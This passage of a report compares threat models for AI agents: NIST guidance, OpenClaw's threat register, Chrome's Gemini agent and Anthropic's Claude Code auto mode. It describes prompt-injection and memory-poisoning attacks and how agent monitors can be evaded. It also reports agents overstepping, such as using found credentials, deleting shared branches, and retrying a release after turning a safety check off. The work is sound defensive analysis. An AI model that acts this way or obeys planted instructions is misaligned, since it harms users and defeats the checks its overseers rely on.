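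The 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security, but on 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition that focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft refers to "SI systems", for "super intelligence", a term federal agencies now use for AI in general. Its abstract still organises the subject by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

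### The case for listing only attacks

A catalogue of attacks is easier to test against than a general list of harms. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. The tester only has to check whether the injection works, whereas a team testing whether an agent makes harmful mistakes has to run many ordinary tasks and decide what counts as a mistake.

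ATLAS also leaves out speculative techniques because it requires published research or a documented incident for each one. A technique's maturity grade shows which kind of evidence supports it.

Shared names for attacks are also useful. If the hotel's security contractor reports context poisoning to the assistant's maker, both can look up the same ATLAS entry. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Verizon Business, contributed to the latest phase of work on ATLAS, and OpenClaw's maintainers built their own threat register on it.

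These are good reasons to have a catalogue, but they don't require anyone to leave accidents out. The Replit incident would meet an evidence requirement, and accidents could have reference numbers too.

A better argument is that attackers search for the worst case. Suppose the assistant mishandles one email in ten thousand. Honest guests will trigger an occasional error, but a fraudster who finds wording that causes one can send that wording every day to every hotel with the same software. Average error rates are therefore a poor guide to security, and it makes sense for attack specialists to keep a separate list with separate methods.

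The cost appears when an operator uses that list as its whole threat model. MITRE gives four mitigations for data destruction through an agent's tools:

- narrower permissions for the tools
- human approval of the agent's actions
- guardrails, which check what goes into and comes out of the model
- limits on tool use when the agent is processing untrusted data

The first two measures would also help against an agent that deletes the wrong records by mistake. Limits tied to untrusted data would do nothing if the agent misread an instruction from its own manager, and guardrails built to detect attacks would probably do little. An operator could adopt only the last two, mark the threat as mitigated and remain just as exposed to accidents. Kumar and colleagues' incident registry contains many accidents, which suggests that this exposure is real.

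### Harms without an attacker in NIST's other documents

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 as a companion to the agency's general framework for managing AI risk. Most of ATLAS would fit under just one of the profile's twelve risks, information security. Several of the others can arise without an attacker. Confabulation is false output that the model states confidently, such as a hotel chatbot's promise of a refund the hotel never offered. Harmful bias can come from the training data. "Human-AI configuration" includes people relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it.

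The profile is much broader than the attack taxonomy but less precise about how harm occurs. It includes environmental impacts and intellectual property, which matter to an organisation deciding whether to use generative AI at all. An engineer who has to decide whether the assistant may delete a booking would find MITRE's list of mitigations more useful.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in January 2026. The request distinguishes three sources of risk specific to agents built on machine learning: attacks through hostile or poisoned data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that pose a risk even though nobody has compromised them.

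NIST counts the pursuit of wrong objectives as a security risk if the behaviour threatens the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information or systems. The request's text on uncompromised models gives as examples models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking. An agent that deletes the backups to save money would qualify, because it makes data unavailable. An ordinary mix-up between two guests fits the general wording, since it breaches confidentiality, but it doesn't resemble either example.

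NIST's request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, so it leaves out ordinary chatbots. It also excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It does ask about people who deal with an agent without being its users, such as the hotel's guests, but it doesn't mention human insiders or an agent's persistent memory. These last two omissions are weaker evidence of neglect than they would be in a finished catalogue, because NIST called its list of topics non-exhaustive and invited other relevant material.

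*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also thought established security practices remain relevant but need adapting, and they wanted government guidance on implementation.

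Some guidance followed in the autumn. Part of it covers how agents prove who they are and what they may do, which is the subject of a series that includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Another part, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers agents that act without instructions. It comes closest to treating model misbehaviour as a category of its own.

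NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A footnote excludes prompt injection and deliberate backdoors because in those cases the agent is following someone's instructions. This reverses the scope of the attack taxonomy, which covers attacks and leaves out failures that involve no attacker.

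They also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. But an unauthorised payment or message can be a control incident even if it breaches no computer system.

The Replit incident fits this definition well, since the agent reportedly acted against instructions to change nothing. Simple mistakes fit less well. When the hotel's assistant sends one Martin's itinerary to the other Martin, it is doing the kind of task the hotel gave it, and it is debatable whether it has "compromised" a policy. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that the practices may apply to those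 who deploy such agents, but they were not writing for a hotel with a reservations assistant.

Their ten practices are voluntary, and several would protect against attackers too. They include giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections and being able to stop it quickly. They also include expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings frequently, as security engineers normally assume human intruders will.

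NIST is starting to widen the scope of its work on incident response. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a meeting notice, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

A combined approach would help because these definitions sort events by cause, while the operator sees the effect first. If the hotel's bookings disappear overnight, the manager can't tell whether the assistant misunderstood a request, overstepped its instructions or obeyed a sentence hidden in an email. In each case, the manager should first stop the agent, restore the data and preserve the evidence. To find the cause afterwards, the hotel would need logs of what the assistant did and what text the model received before it acted.

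## OpenClaw's threat register and its list of excluded reports

OpenClaw's maintainers publish a threat register built on ATLAS and a security policy, SECURITY.md, which lists the kinds of report they won't accept as vulnerabilities. Direct prompt injection has top priority in the register, but the policy excludes it unless the attacker also gets past another control. Both positions can make sense, because maintainers use a register to warn people about danger and a report scope to tell researchers which defects they will fix.

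### What OpenClaw connects

People run OpenClaw as a personal agent on their own computer or a rented server. The owner writes to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another messaging app. A program called the gateway checks who sent each message and passes it to an agent. According to OpenClaw's Trust page, the agent can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, send messages and schedule tasks.

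The agent stores its memory in plain text files, `MEMORY.md` and a folder of notes, which it can search in later sessions. Owners can also add skills, which are extensions they download from a marketplace called ClawHub. If the hotel used OpenClaw for its reservations mailbox, a sentence in a guest's email could influence a program that can delete files on the hotel's computer.

### Five trust boundaries and six data flows

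OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* places five trust boundaries between outsiders and the agent's powers:

1. Channel access: the gateway accepts messages from approved senders. A new sender needs a pairing code, which expires after an hour.
2. Session isolation: the gateway keeps a separate conversation for each combination of agent, messaging channel and sender.
3. Tool execution: commands run either in a sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment, or directly on the host computer under approval rules.
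4. External content: OpenClaw puts markers around web pages, emails and other outside text, and adds a security notice for the model.
5. Supply chain: ClawHub scans skills for dangerous code and requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old.

The external content boundary is a weaker kind of protection than channel access because its markers work only if the model follows them, whereas ordinary code can refuse a stranger's message. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* calls the markers "soft guidance an adaptive attacker can erode".

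The register also lists six data flows, with a protection for each: the user's messages to the gateway, the gateway's messages to the agent, tool calls, web requests, skill code from ClawHub, and replies to the messaging channel. Teams map data flows to find what might go wrong along each one. The register omits the flow between the agent and its memory files and, for owners who use a hosted model, the flow of prompts to the model provider. This may be why it has no entry for poisoned memory files or for a dishonest employee at the provider.

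### Twenty-two threats, each with an attacker

The maintainers group their threats by ATLAS tactic:

| Tactic | Threats |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning for exposed gateways; probing chat accounts to find those an agent manages |
| Initial access | Intercepting a pairing code; impersonating an approved sender; stealing login tokens |
| Execution | Direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; manipulating a tool's arguments; evading command approval |
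| Persistence | Publishing a malicious skill; poisoning a skill's update; altering the agent's configuration |
| Defence evasion | Getting past ClawHub's moderation; escaping the markers around outside text |
| Discovery | Listing the agent's tools; extracting data from a session |
| Collection and exfiltration | Sending data to an outside address; sending messages with sensitive data; harvesting credentials through a skill |
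| Impact | Running commands; exhausting credits or computing power; making the agent send offensive content |

Every entry in OpenClaw's threat register involves an attacker. Of the 22 descriptions, 21 begin with the word "Attacker". The other begins with "Malicious skill", and someone must have written that skill.

Accidents would fit most naturally under OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)*. That section attributes unauthorised commands to prompt injection combined with a bypass of the approval rules, and exhausted credits to automated floods of messages and expensive tool calls. It doesn't mention that an agent could also run an unauthorised command by misreading its owner and deleting the wrong folder, or exhaust credits by getting stuck in a loop.

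The register doesn't mention model misbehaviour, but OpenClaw's other documents mention it briefly. The Trust page warns that an agent with overly permissive settings can cause damage "even without injection", and the security policy describes command approvals as a guard against accidental execution.

OpenClaw's register gives more attention to effects that outlast a session. Under *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, it covers malicious skills, poisoned updates and altered settings, but leaves out text planted in memory files. That threat was known. MITRE's study of OpenClaw included an attack that planted instructions for future prompts, and *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), an outside analysis from February, listed poisoning of the agent's memory store as a high-severity threat.

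### How the risk matrix ranks them

The risk matrix rates 13 of the 22 threats by likelihood and impact. Three are critical and have the top priority, P0: direct prompt injection, malicious skills, and credential harvesting through skills. Indirect prompt injection is one level lower. That order is debatable for a personal agent. Direct injection arrives in channel messages, which the gateway restricts to approved senders, while indirect injection can come from anyone who hides text on a web page.

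The overall risk levels don't follow mechanically from the likelihood and impact ratings. Credential harvesting and unauthorised commands both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the first is rated critical overall and the second only high. The maintainers must have used some further judgment, which they don't explain. The matrix also leaves out the manipulation of tool arguments, although its own entry lists the residual risk (the risk that remains after existing defences) as "high". A general matrix can't reflect what a particular owner has to lose, which is why *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts its assessment of an OpenClaw deployment from the deployment's assets.

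In February, the maintainers called the residual risk of direct injection critical because their defences could detect attacks but not block them. They now call it "model-tier dependent", citing a crowdsourced contest in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest scored attacks on concealment as well as execution, so these rates may leave out attacks that succeeded without being concealed.

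Even a 0.5% success rate is a substantial risk when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The maintainers add that attackers who adapt to the defences still succeed more than 80% of the time against even the best defences. They have left direct injection at critical in the matrix, which seems right given these numbers.

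### Which reports the maintainers reject

By March 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* had eleven exclusions. Three of them bear most directly on the threats above:

- prompt injection by itself, where the attacker gets past no policy, authentication or sandbox boundary
- attacks between operators who share one gateway but don't trust each other
- attacks that require write access to trusted local state, which includes the configuration and the memory files

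If a researcher reports that a malicious email got the agent to run a command the owner's settings allow, the maintainers would close the report without changing any code. The report would count if the email got the agent to change a setting that OpenClaw is supposed to protect from the agent, because this crosses a boundary. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records a high-severity flaw of this second kind, fixed in release 2026.4.23.

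A July advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), describes a flaw that let model output choose an address on the owner's machine to which the software would send the gateway's credentials. Ordinary code should have checked the address, so the maintainers could fix the flaw without making the model harder to manipulate.

The same distinction applies to add-ons. Malicious skills are a P0 threat in the register, but the maintainers reject reports that only show a malicious plugin doing harm after the owner has installed it. Plugins are extensions that run inside the gateway's own process. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a March advisory, clarifies that the project treats them as trusted code.

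### One trusted operator

Most of the exclusions rest on the assumption in OpenClaw's *Security trust model* that each gateway serves a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The maintainers trust anyone who has logged in to the gateway, so they consider it intended behavior if one operator can read another's conversations.

This is much like the usual assumption about a personal computer, where nobody reports owners' ability to delete their own files as a security flaw. The assumption also explains the exclusion for memory files. Someone who can already edit files on the owner's machine has little to gain from planting a false memory, since they could change the agent's settings directly.

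If two reservations clerks shared a gateway, a dishonest one could read the other's conversations without exploiting any flaw. The policy explicitly excludes this kind of insider and recommends running separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. A hotel can act on this advice more easily than on OWASP's lists and ATLAS, which barely cover insiders.

OpenClaw's maintainers warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the owner has given it. They consider this acceptable among colleagues who trust each other. Guests are a harder case for the hotel because its reservations mailbox is meant to receive messages from strangers.

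The assumption also works less well for memory. The policy states that the model is "not a trusted principal" and that injected text may manipulate it. But it treats the memory files as trusted, and the agent can write to files in the folder where they are kept. An attacker might therefore alter the agent's memory without logging in, through a web page that gets the agent to make the change. It is unclear how the maintainers would handle a report of this attack. The memory exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the attacker needs no write access of their own, but the maintainers could still close the report as prompt injection without a boundary bypass.

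### How the wording changed

The register is dated 4 February 2026, and the maintainers added it to the official repository on 8 February. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), as the page was then called, contained the sentence "Nothing is explicitly out of scope for this threat model." At that time, OpenClaw's security policy in the same repository already excluded exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and "prompt injection attacks". It made no exception for prompt injection attacks that crossed a boundary.

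The maintainers then added exclusions to the policy but narrowed the one for prompt injection. Release 2026.2.19 of OpenClaw still had the original three exclusions, and a later version added shared gateways and memory files. By March, the list had eleven exclusions, and the one for prompt injection applied only to attacks without a boundary bypass. The policy therefore now covered reports of injections that escaped the sandbox.

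The register took longer to change. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) still contained the old sentence on 25 May. By 9 July, the maintainers had replaced it with examples of excluded reports and a reference to SECURITY.md as the authority on report scope. They also noted the exclusion under "Current mitigations" in the entry for direct prompt injection, which is an odd place because declining reports about an attack does not stop it.

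The old sentence was technically compatible with the policy, since a threat can be within a threat model even if reports about it are not accepted. But readers could easily have taken it as a promise about which reports would be accepted. The Trust page conflicts with the policy more clearly, because it says "nothing is out of scope" for the whole security programme, which includes the handling of vulnerability reports.

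### Do the exclusions hide a known risk?

A critic could argue that the maintainers rate an attack as critical but reject reports of it. OpenClaw's default settings strengthen this criticism, because they let an agent with a single trusted operator run commands on the host computer without asking for approval. One of the register's example attacks injects a prompt, bypasses the approval check, and then executes commands. A default installation has no approval check to bypass, so injection can lead straight to execution. The maintainers can close a report of this because the attacker crosses no boundary. The attack would count as a vulnerability if it had to defeat a faulty approval check, even though that would make it harder to carry out.

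Still, the maintainers describe the default openly in their trust model and tell owners to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage in advance. They also write that most failures happen because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked, not because of exotic exploits. The risk was harder to find while the register didn't mention the exclusions, but both documents were public throughout.

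A more charitable view is that the exclusions separate defects the project can fix from weaknesses that all such agents share. This view fits prompt injection well, because no patch to OpenClaw would make a language model immune to it. The project also has no budget to pay for reports and receives many AI-generated findings from automated scanners. Without the exclusion, researchers could keep submitting variations of the same attack.

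Gu (2026) classified 190 security advisories filed against OpenClaw and found vulnerabilities in many parts of it, including the command policy, the gateway, the sandbox and the browser tools. But these advisories are poor evidence of how common prompt injection is, because the maintainers' rules keep most pure injection reports from becoming advisories.

Someone whose vulnerability report is excluded can still propose the problem as a threat, so the exclusion need not remove it from public view. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* invites anyone to describe a scenario in their own words, without any knowledge of security frameworks, and the maintainers aim to review submissions within 48 hours. A vulnerability report, by contrast, must include steps to reproduce the problem, evidence of its impact and advice on how to fix it.

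The charitable view is much less convincing for the defaults. OpenClaw's maintainers chose to let it run commands without approval by default, while other agents can ask first. In February, the register recommended making the sandbox the default. The current entry calls running without a sandbox "a deliberate operator choice", but an owner who has never opened the settings hasn't made any choice. Treating memory files as trusted is also a design decision, since an agent could record where each memory came from and give less weight to those from web pages.

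The exclusions therefore cover a weakness of language models, a limit on supported uses, and several decisions the maintainers could reverse. The charitable view is right about the first two. When the maintainers close a report about one of these decisions, they confirm that the software works as designed, but the owner learns little about whether the design is safe.

### What a reader of only one document would miss

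Someone who read only the register would probably overestimate two of the boundaries. The maintainers state elsewhere that session identifiers only route messages, so session isolation does not protect users from one another. By default, an agent with tools and no sandbox can read every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts.

The register's diagram also labels the Docker sandbox "default", whereas the March policy gives "off" as the default sandbox mode. This is probably because Docker is the default type of sandbox once an owner turns sandboxing on. The Trust page adds to the confusion by stating that OpenClaw denies unapproved commands by default.

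The security policy covers which reports OpenClaw rejects, but it has much less than the threat register on how exposed an installation is. The register lists that OpenClaw stores login tokens unencrypted on disk, runs skills with the agent's own privileges, lets the agent send data to any external address, and doesn't limit how many messages each sender can send. Someone who read only the policy might even take the exclusion of prompt injection as a sign that the attack is minor.

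OpenClaw's threat register and its list of excluded reports together give a hotel manager good reasons to run the reservations assistant on its own machine, turn on the sandbox and restrict where the assistant can send data. Neither has an entry for an assistant that confuses two guests called Martin or saves a false note about who pays by invoice.

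## Chrome's security design for a browsing agent

In Chrome, Google's language model Gemini can click, type and move between websites on a user's behalf. Google makes most of the security decisions for this agent itself, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers leave many to the owner. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explained the design for the browser's security team in December 2025. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same main parts the following August, so the account still seems to be current.

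### The attacker and what is at stake

Parker's post identifies an adversary, several assets and a main threat, though Parker doesn't call it a threat model. The adversary is anyone who can put content in front of the agent, such as the owner of a malicious site, a stranger who writes a product review, or an advertiser whose content appears in an iframe (a frame that displays one site inside another site's page). The main new threat is indirect prompt injection, which could make the agent start a payment or send out private data.

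The assets to protect are the user's money, private data and logged-in accounts. The accounts need special protection because many tasks require the agent to work across websites, which browsers normally keep apart. Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin (roughly, one website) can't read another origin's data. But an attacker who controlled the agent could have it read the user's webmail and type the contents into a form on another site, even if neither site had a flaw.

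### What each defence assumes

The planner, the model that plans the agent's actions, has to read web pages, so Parker treats it as inherently vulnerable. Google trains it on known attacks and uses "spotlighting", a technique that directs the model to follow the user's instructions over text on a page. Most of the other defences limit the damage if the planner follows an attacker's text anyway.

One of these is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's stated goal. After a veto, the planner tries a different plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't use a page to send it instructions.

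The design assumes that the metadata gives the critic enough detail to judge an action, and that a hijacked planner can't slip persuasive text into that metadata. Parker claims only that the critic can't be poisoned "directly" from the web. Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini, so they may share some errors.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant. The agent has read-only access to some and may click and type on others. Chrome can enforce part of this with ordinary code, for example by never sending the model the contents of an unrelated advertisement. Another fixed rule restricts model-generated web addresses to known, public ones, because an attacker could otherwise hide private data in an address and collect it when the agent opens that address.

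These origin sets assume that Chrome can identify which sites a task needs. Ordinary code can enforce a set reliably, but a variant of the critic decides whether to add a new site, so the protection still depends partly on a model's judgment. Google's first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, so it presumably couldn't enforce a separate limit on reading. Berschadski doesn't mention whether Google has since added one.

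Chrome asks the user for confirmation in three situations:

- before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records
- before it signs in with Google Password Manager, whose stored passwords the model can't access directly
- before a purchase, a message or another consequential action

A fixed list determines which sites are sensitive. The third kind of confirmation is less certain because the software has to recognise consequential actions, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". All three kinds depend on users reading what they approve, so decision fatigue weakens them.

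The last defence is a classifier that checks every page for prompt injection while the planner works. If it flags content as a deliberate attempt to mislead the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker concedes that the classifier can't catch everything.

Google tests these defences by automatically generating malicious websites and measuring how often their attacks on the agent succeed. It prioritises attacks that could spread widely, through advertisements or social media, and those that could cause lasting harm. The post doesn't include the success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each defence contributes.

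### One shopping task

Parker illustrates the design with an agent shopping for T-shirts. Suppose the hotel's manager asks it to put twenty plain T-shirts for the kitchen staff in a shop's cart and go to the checkout. One of the shop's product reviews contains hidden text that tells the agent to copy the manager's latest emails into the review form. Under the full design, the task would go roughly like this:

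1. The planner proposes opening the shop's website. The gating function judges the site relevant and lets the agent act there.
2. The classifier checks the page. If it recognises the hidden text as an attack, Chrome blocks the actions that would follow from it.
3. If the classifier misses the text, the planner may propose opening the manager's webmail. The gating function should refuse, because buying T-shirts doesn't require email.
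4. If the manager had already shared the webmail tab with the agent, the planner could have the emails without opening anything. It might then propose typing them into the review form, on a site where it may type. The critic should veto this because posting a review doesn't serve the manager's goal.
5. The planner returns to the task and adds the T-shirts to the cart, with the critic's approval. If the shop requires a login, Chrome asks the manager before using a stored password.
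6. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the manager to complete the purchase.

The fourth step is why the design has both a critic and origin sets, since the sets can't prevent misuse of a site the task needs.

A subtler attack might get past both of them. The fake review could claim that only the premium T-shirt, at three times the price, survives hotel laundering. Buying that shirt would serve the stated goal, the shop is an approved site, and the classifier might treat the review as an ordinary opinion. To stop the purchase, the manager would have to notice the price on the payment page. False reviews also mislead human shoppers, but here the manager may never see the review that determined the agent's choice.

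### Mistakes, and what the design trusts

An agent could also make a mistake in the same shop without an attacker. If it put twenty packs of five T-shirts in the cart, the classifier would have nothing to detect and the gating function would not block the action. The critic might detect the error if the metadata included the quantity. Otherwise the manager would have to notice it before paying.

Parker mentions such cases once, describing the confirmations as protection against both "model mistakes and adversarial input". The post presents the critic and the origin sets as defences against attack, but they probably help with mistakes too, because neither depends on why the planner proposed a bad action. If the agent tried to open the webmail by mistake, the gating function should block it just as it would during an attack.

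The design trusts Google, the critic, the gating function, the user and the user's stated goal. The critic checks whether an action serves that goal, but the post doesn't say that it judges whether the goal is acceptable. If a dishonest clerk used the manager's unlocked computer to ask the agent for a download of the guest list, or a guest used the agent to send threatening messages, every step would serve the stated goal. Gemini might refuse for other reasons, but the post doesn't discuss misuse by the user.

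It doesn't mention insiders either, whether they work for the user's employer or for Google. Berschadski partly addresses insiders at the employer, for companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium. These companies can apply the same data-protection rules to agents that they apply to risky actions by employees, and an agent can't open data that its employee isn't allowed to see. A clerk therefore couldn't use the agent to get around the hotel's access rules, but a clerk with legitimate access to the guest list could still misuse the list unless a data-protection rule blocked the transfer.

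### Sessions and memory

Chrome tracks the origin sets separately for each session, so the approval that let the agent type on the T-shirt shop's site should not carry over to an unrelated task the following week.

Parker doesn't mention persistent memory, so it is unclear whether the agent stores anything it has read, or how Chrome would treat a stored note in a later session. If the agent did keep such notes, the origin sets might not be enough. A malicious page could plant a false note that "this hotel always orders from" a certain shop. In a later session, the planner could propose that shop without having read any hostile page, and the gating function might well classify the shop as relevant.

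Google had described this threat seven months before it published the Chrome design. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) warned that an agent might summarise a malicious document, store the result as a fact and act on it in unrelated tasks. They recommended giving users control over what the agent remembers and separating memory between users, and possibly between contexts for one user.

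### Google's broader account of agent risk

Díaz and colleagues write about agents in general and identify two main risks. Sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised release of private information, usually because an attacker has tricked the agent. Rogue actions are unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, which can happen without an attacker.

One of their examples closely resembles the hotel's mix-up between two guests called Martin. A user asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential information. In another, an agent misunderstands a button on a complicated website and buys something by accident. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for developers, also includes both causes in its definition, under which an agent can act against the user's intent accidentally (through a hallucination or reasoning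 error) or because of an attack.

The paper recommends two layers of defence. The first is a set of fixed rules that ordinary code applies before each action. For example, a rule might block every purchase over $500 and require confirmation for those between $100 and $500. If the twenty packs of T-shirts cost $35 each, the rule would block the $700 order, whether the agent had misread the label or obeyed a hidden instruction.

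But fixed rules don't handle context well. Sending an email after reading a document is appropriate if the user asked for an emailed summary, but it leaks data if an attacker asked for it. The second layer therefore uses models to judge inputs and plans, as Chrome's critic and classifier do. Díaz and colleagues warn that these models can't provide absolute guarantees and are inadequate by themselves for critical or irreversible actions. Berschadski's later claim that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" is therefore better read as a description of what the critic is meant to do.

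The paper covers accidents and memory much better than the Chrome post, but it provides less evidence about any particular product. Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework" on Google's research site. Shostack, whose four questions many teams use, praised the paper's clear diagrams on the Shostack + Friends Blog but made fun of its principle that agents' powers must have limits. He then acknowledged that writing down even an obvious principle lets people compare other designs with it. A Chrome user could therefore fairly ask Google how the browser meets the paper's recommendations on memory.

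### Which findings earn a reward

Google also pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI products. Google (2023) published its first criteria for these reports in October 2023, and replaced them two years later with a separate reward programme for AI. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* lists six kinds of finding that qualify:

- rogue actions
- theft of sensitive data
- helping someone carry out phishing
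- theft of a model
- context manipulation
- bypassing access controls

The standard rewards depend on the harm and the product. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. An attack that steals sensitive data from either earns up to $15,000. Outstanding reports can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

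"Rogue actions" seems to have a narrower meaning here than in Google's agent security paper. SecurityWeek describes the top rewards as payments for attacks on a victim, which would exclude the email to the wrong Mike. TechRadar reports that the programme also excludes hallucinations and other content problems. These limits are understandable, since attacks are easier to test for than mistakes. Google also has reason to keep its rules narrow, as it paused product reports in its separate open-source programme after a flood of automated and often invalid submissions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

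The reward rules cover persistence more fully than the Chrome post does. They define context manipulation as lasting manipulation of an AI system's environment with little user involvement. A web page that planted a false memory could fit that definition.

Parker offers up to $20,000 for reports that demonstrate a breach of the Chrome agent's security boundaries, and Berschadski repeated the offer in 2026. This resembles OpenClaw's rule that a prompt injection must cross a boundary to count. Getting the agent to open an unrelated, logged-in site would probably qualify. The fake review that sells an expensive T-shirt probably wouldn't, because the agent stays on an approved site and the manager makes the payment.

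### OpenAI's statements about its browsing agents

OpenAI spreads its account of the risks over several pages and products. It closed its own browser, Atlas, in July 2026 and moved some agent features to a desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers the browser that ChatGPT operates on OpenAI's computers. It lists prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions as risks, the last of which needs no attacker. By default, users approve each new website, whereas Chrome leaves most of those decisions to its gating function. ChatGPT also asks before making payments or taking other actions that are hard to reverse, and a second model checks sign-in requests for signs of deception. The page warns that logins persist for later tasks but doesn't mention insiders or memory.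 OpenAI discusses misuse and misalignment separately, in its company-wide statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. Memory matters most for "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which share memories with ChatGPT. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories, so a user who suspected a web page of planting a false memory would have no direct way to find it.

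## Claude Code's four causes of dangerous actions

Parker's account of the Chrome agent mentions the model's own mistakes only once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives such mistakes much more attention in its threat model for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, only one of which requires an attacker.

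In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each one. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation, so the threat model now matters for everyday use.

### How the four causes differ

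Anthropic gives each cause a short definition:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes initiative that the user wouldn't approve. It might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something it judged to be in the way.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach. It might think that a resource is only for testing when other people share it, or that a branch (a separate line of work on the code) is its own when it isn't.
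- Prompt injection: instructions that someone planted in a file, web page or tool output redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice.

Suppose the hotel's developer asks Claude Code to delete some old test bookings. If the agent lacks permission, finds the manager's password in a settings file and uses it, that is overeager behaviour. If it deletes real bookings because it confuses the live database with the test copy, it has made an honest mistake. If it obeys a hidden instruction in a downloaded file to delete everything, the cause is prompt injection. A misaligned agent might delete the hotel's logs to hide that it was working towards some other aim.

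Overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and misalignment are all forms of model misbehaviour. Anthropic distinguishes between them more clearly than OWASP does in its entry on rogue agents.

Most of the examples come from a log that Anthropic keeps of its own agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic adapted several more examples from the log to show what auto mode should block:

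- An agent got a login error partway through a task and searched through settings files for other credentials.
- A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.
- An agent that wanted to share a script for debugging tried to post it on an outside code-sharing service.
- A safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, so the agent tried again with the check turned off.

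Anthropic attributes the first three cases in the log to overeagerness. That label doesn't fit the deleted branches very well, because an agent that misreads an instruction has made a mistake about what the user wants. Nobody can directly observe what an agent understood, so it may be easier to sort incidents by what the user authorised. An agent overstepped if the user never permitted that kind of action, and made a mistake if the user permitted it but the agent applied it to the wrong thing. By this test, turning off the safety check was an overstep and choosing the wrong job was a mistake.

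Anthropic doesn't list assets separately, but its rules for what to block show that it wants to protect the code and its history, credentials, confidential data, live systems, and other people's work on shared machines.

### How often agents overstep

Overeagerness is not specific to Claude. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three models from other companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway, and had another model continue it in the user's place. That model steered the session towards one of three situations in which the agent might overstep. They ran 900 tests in total.

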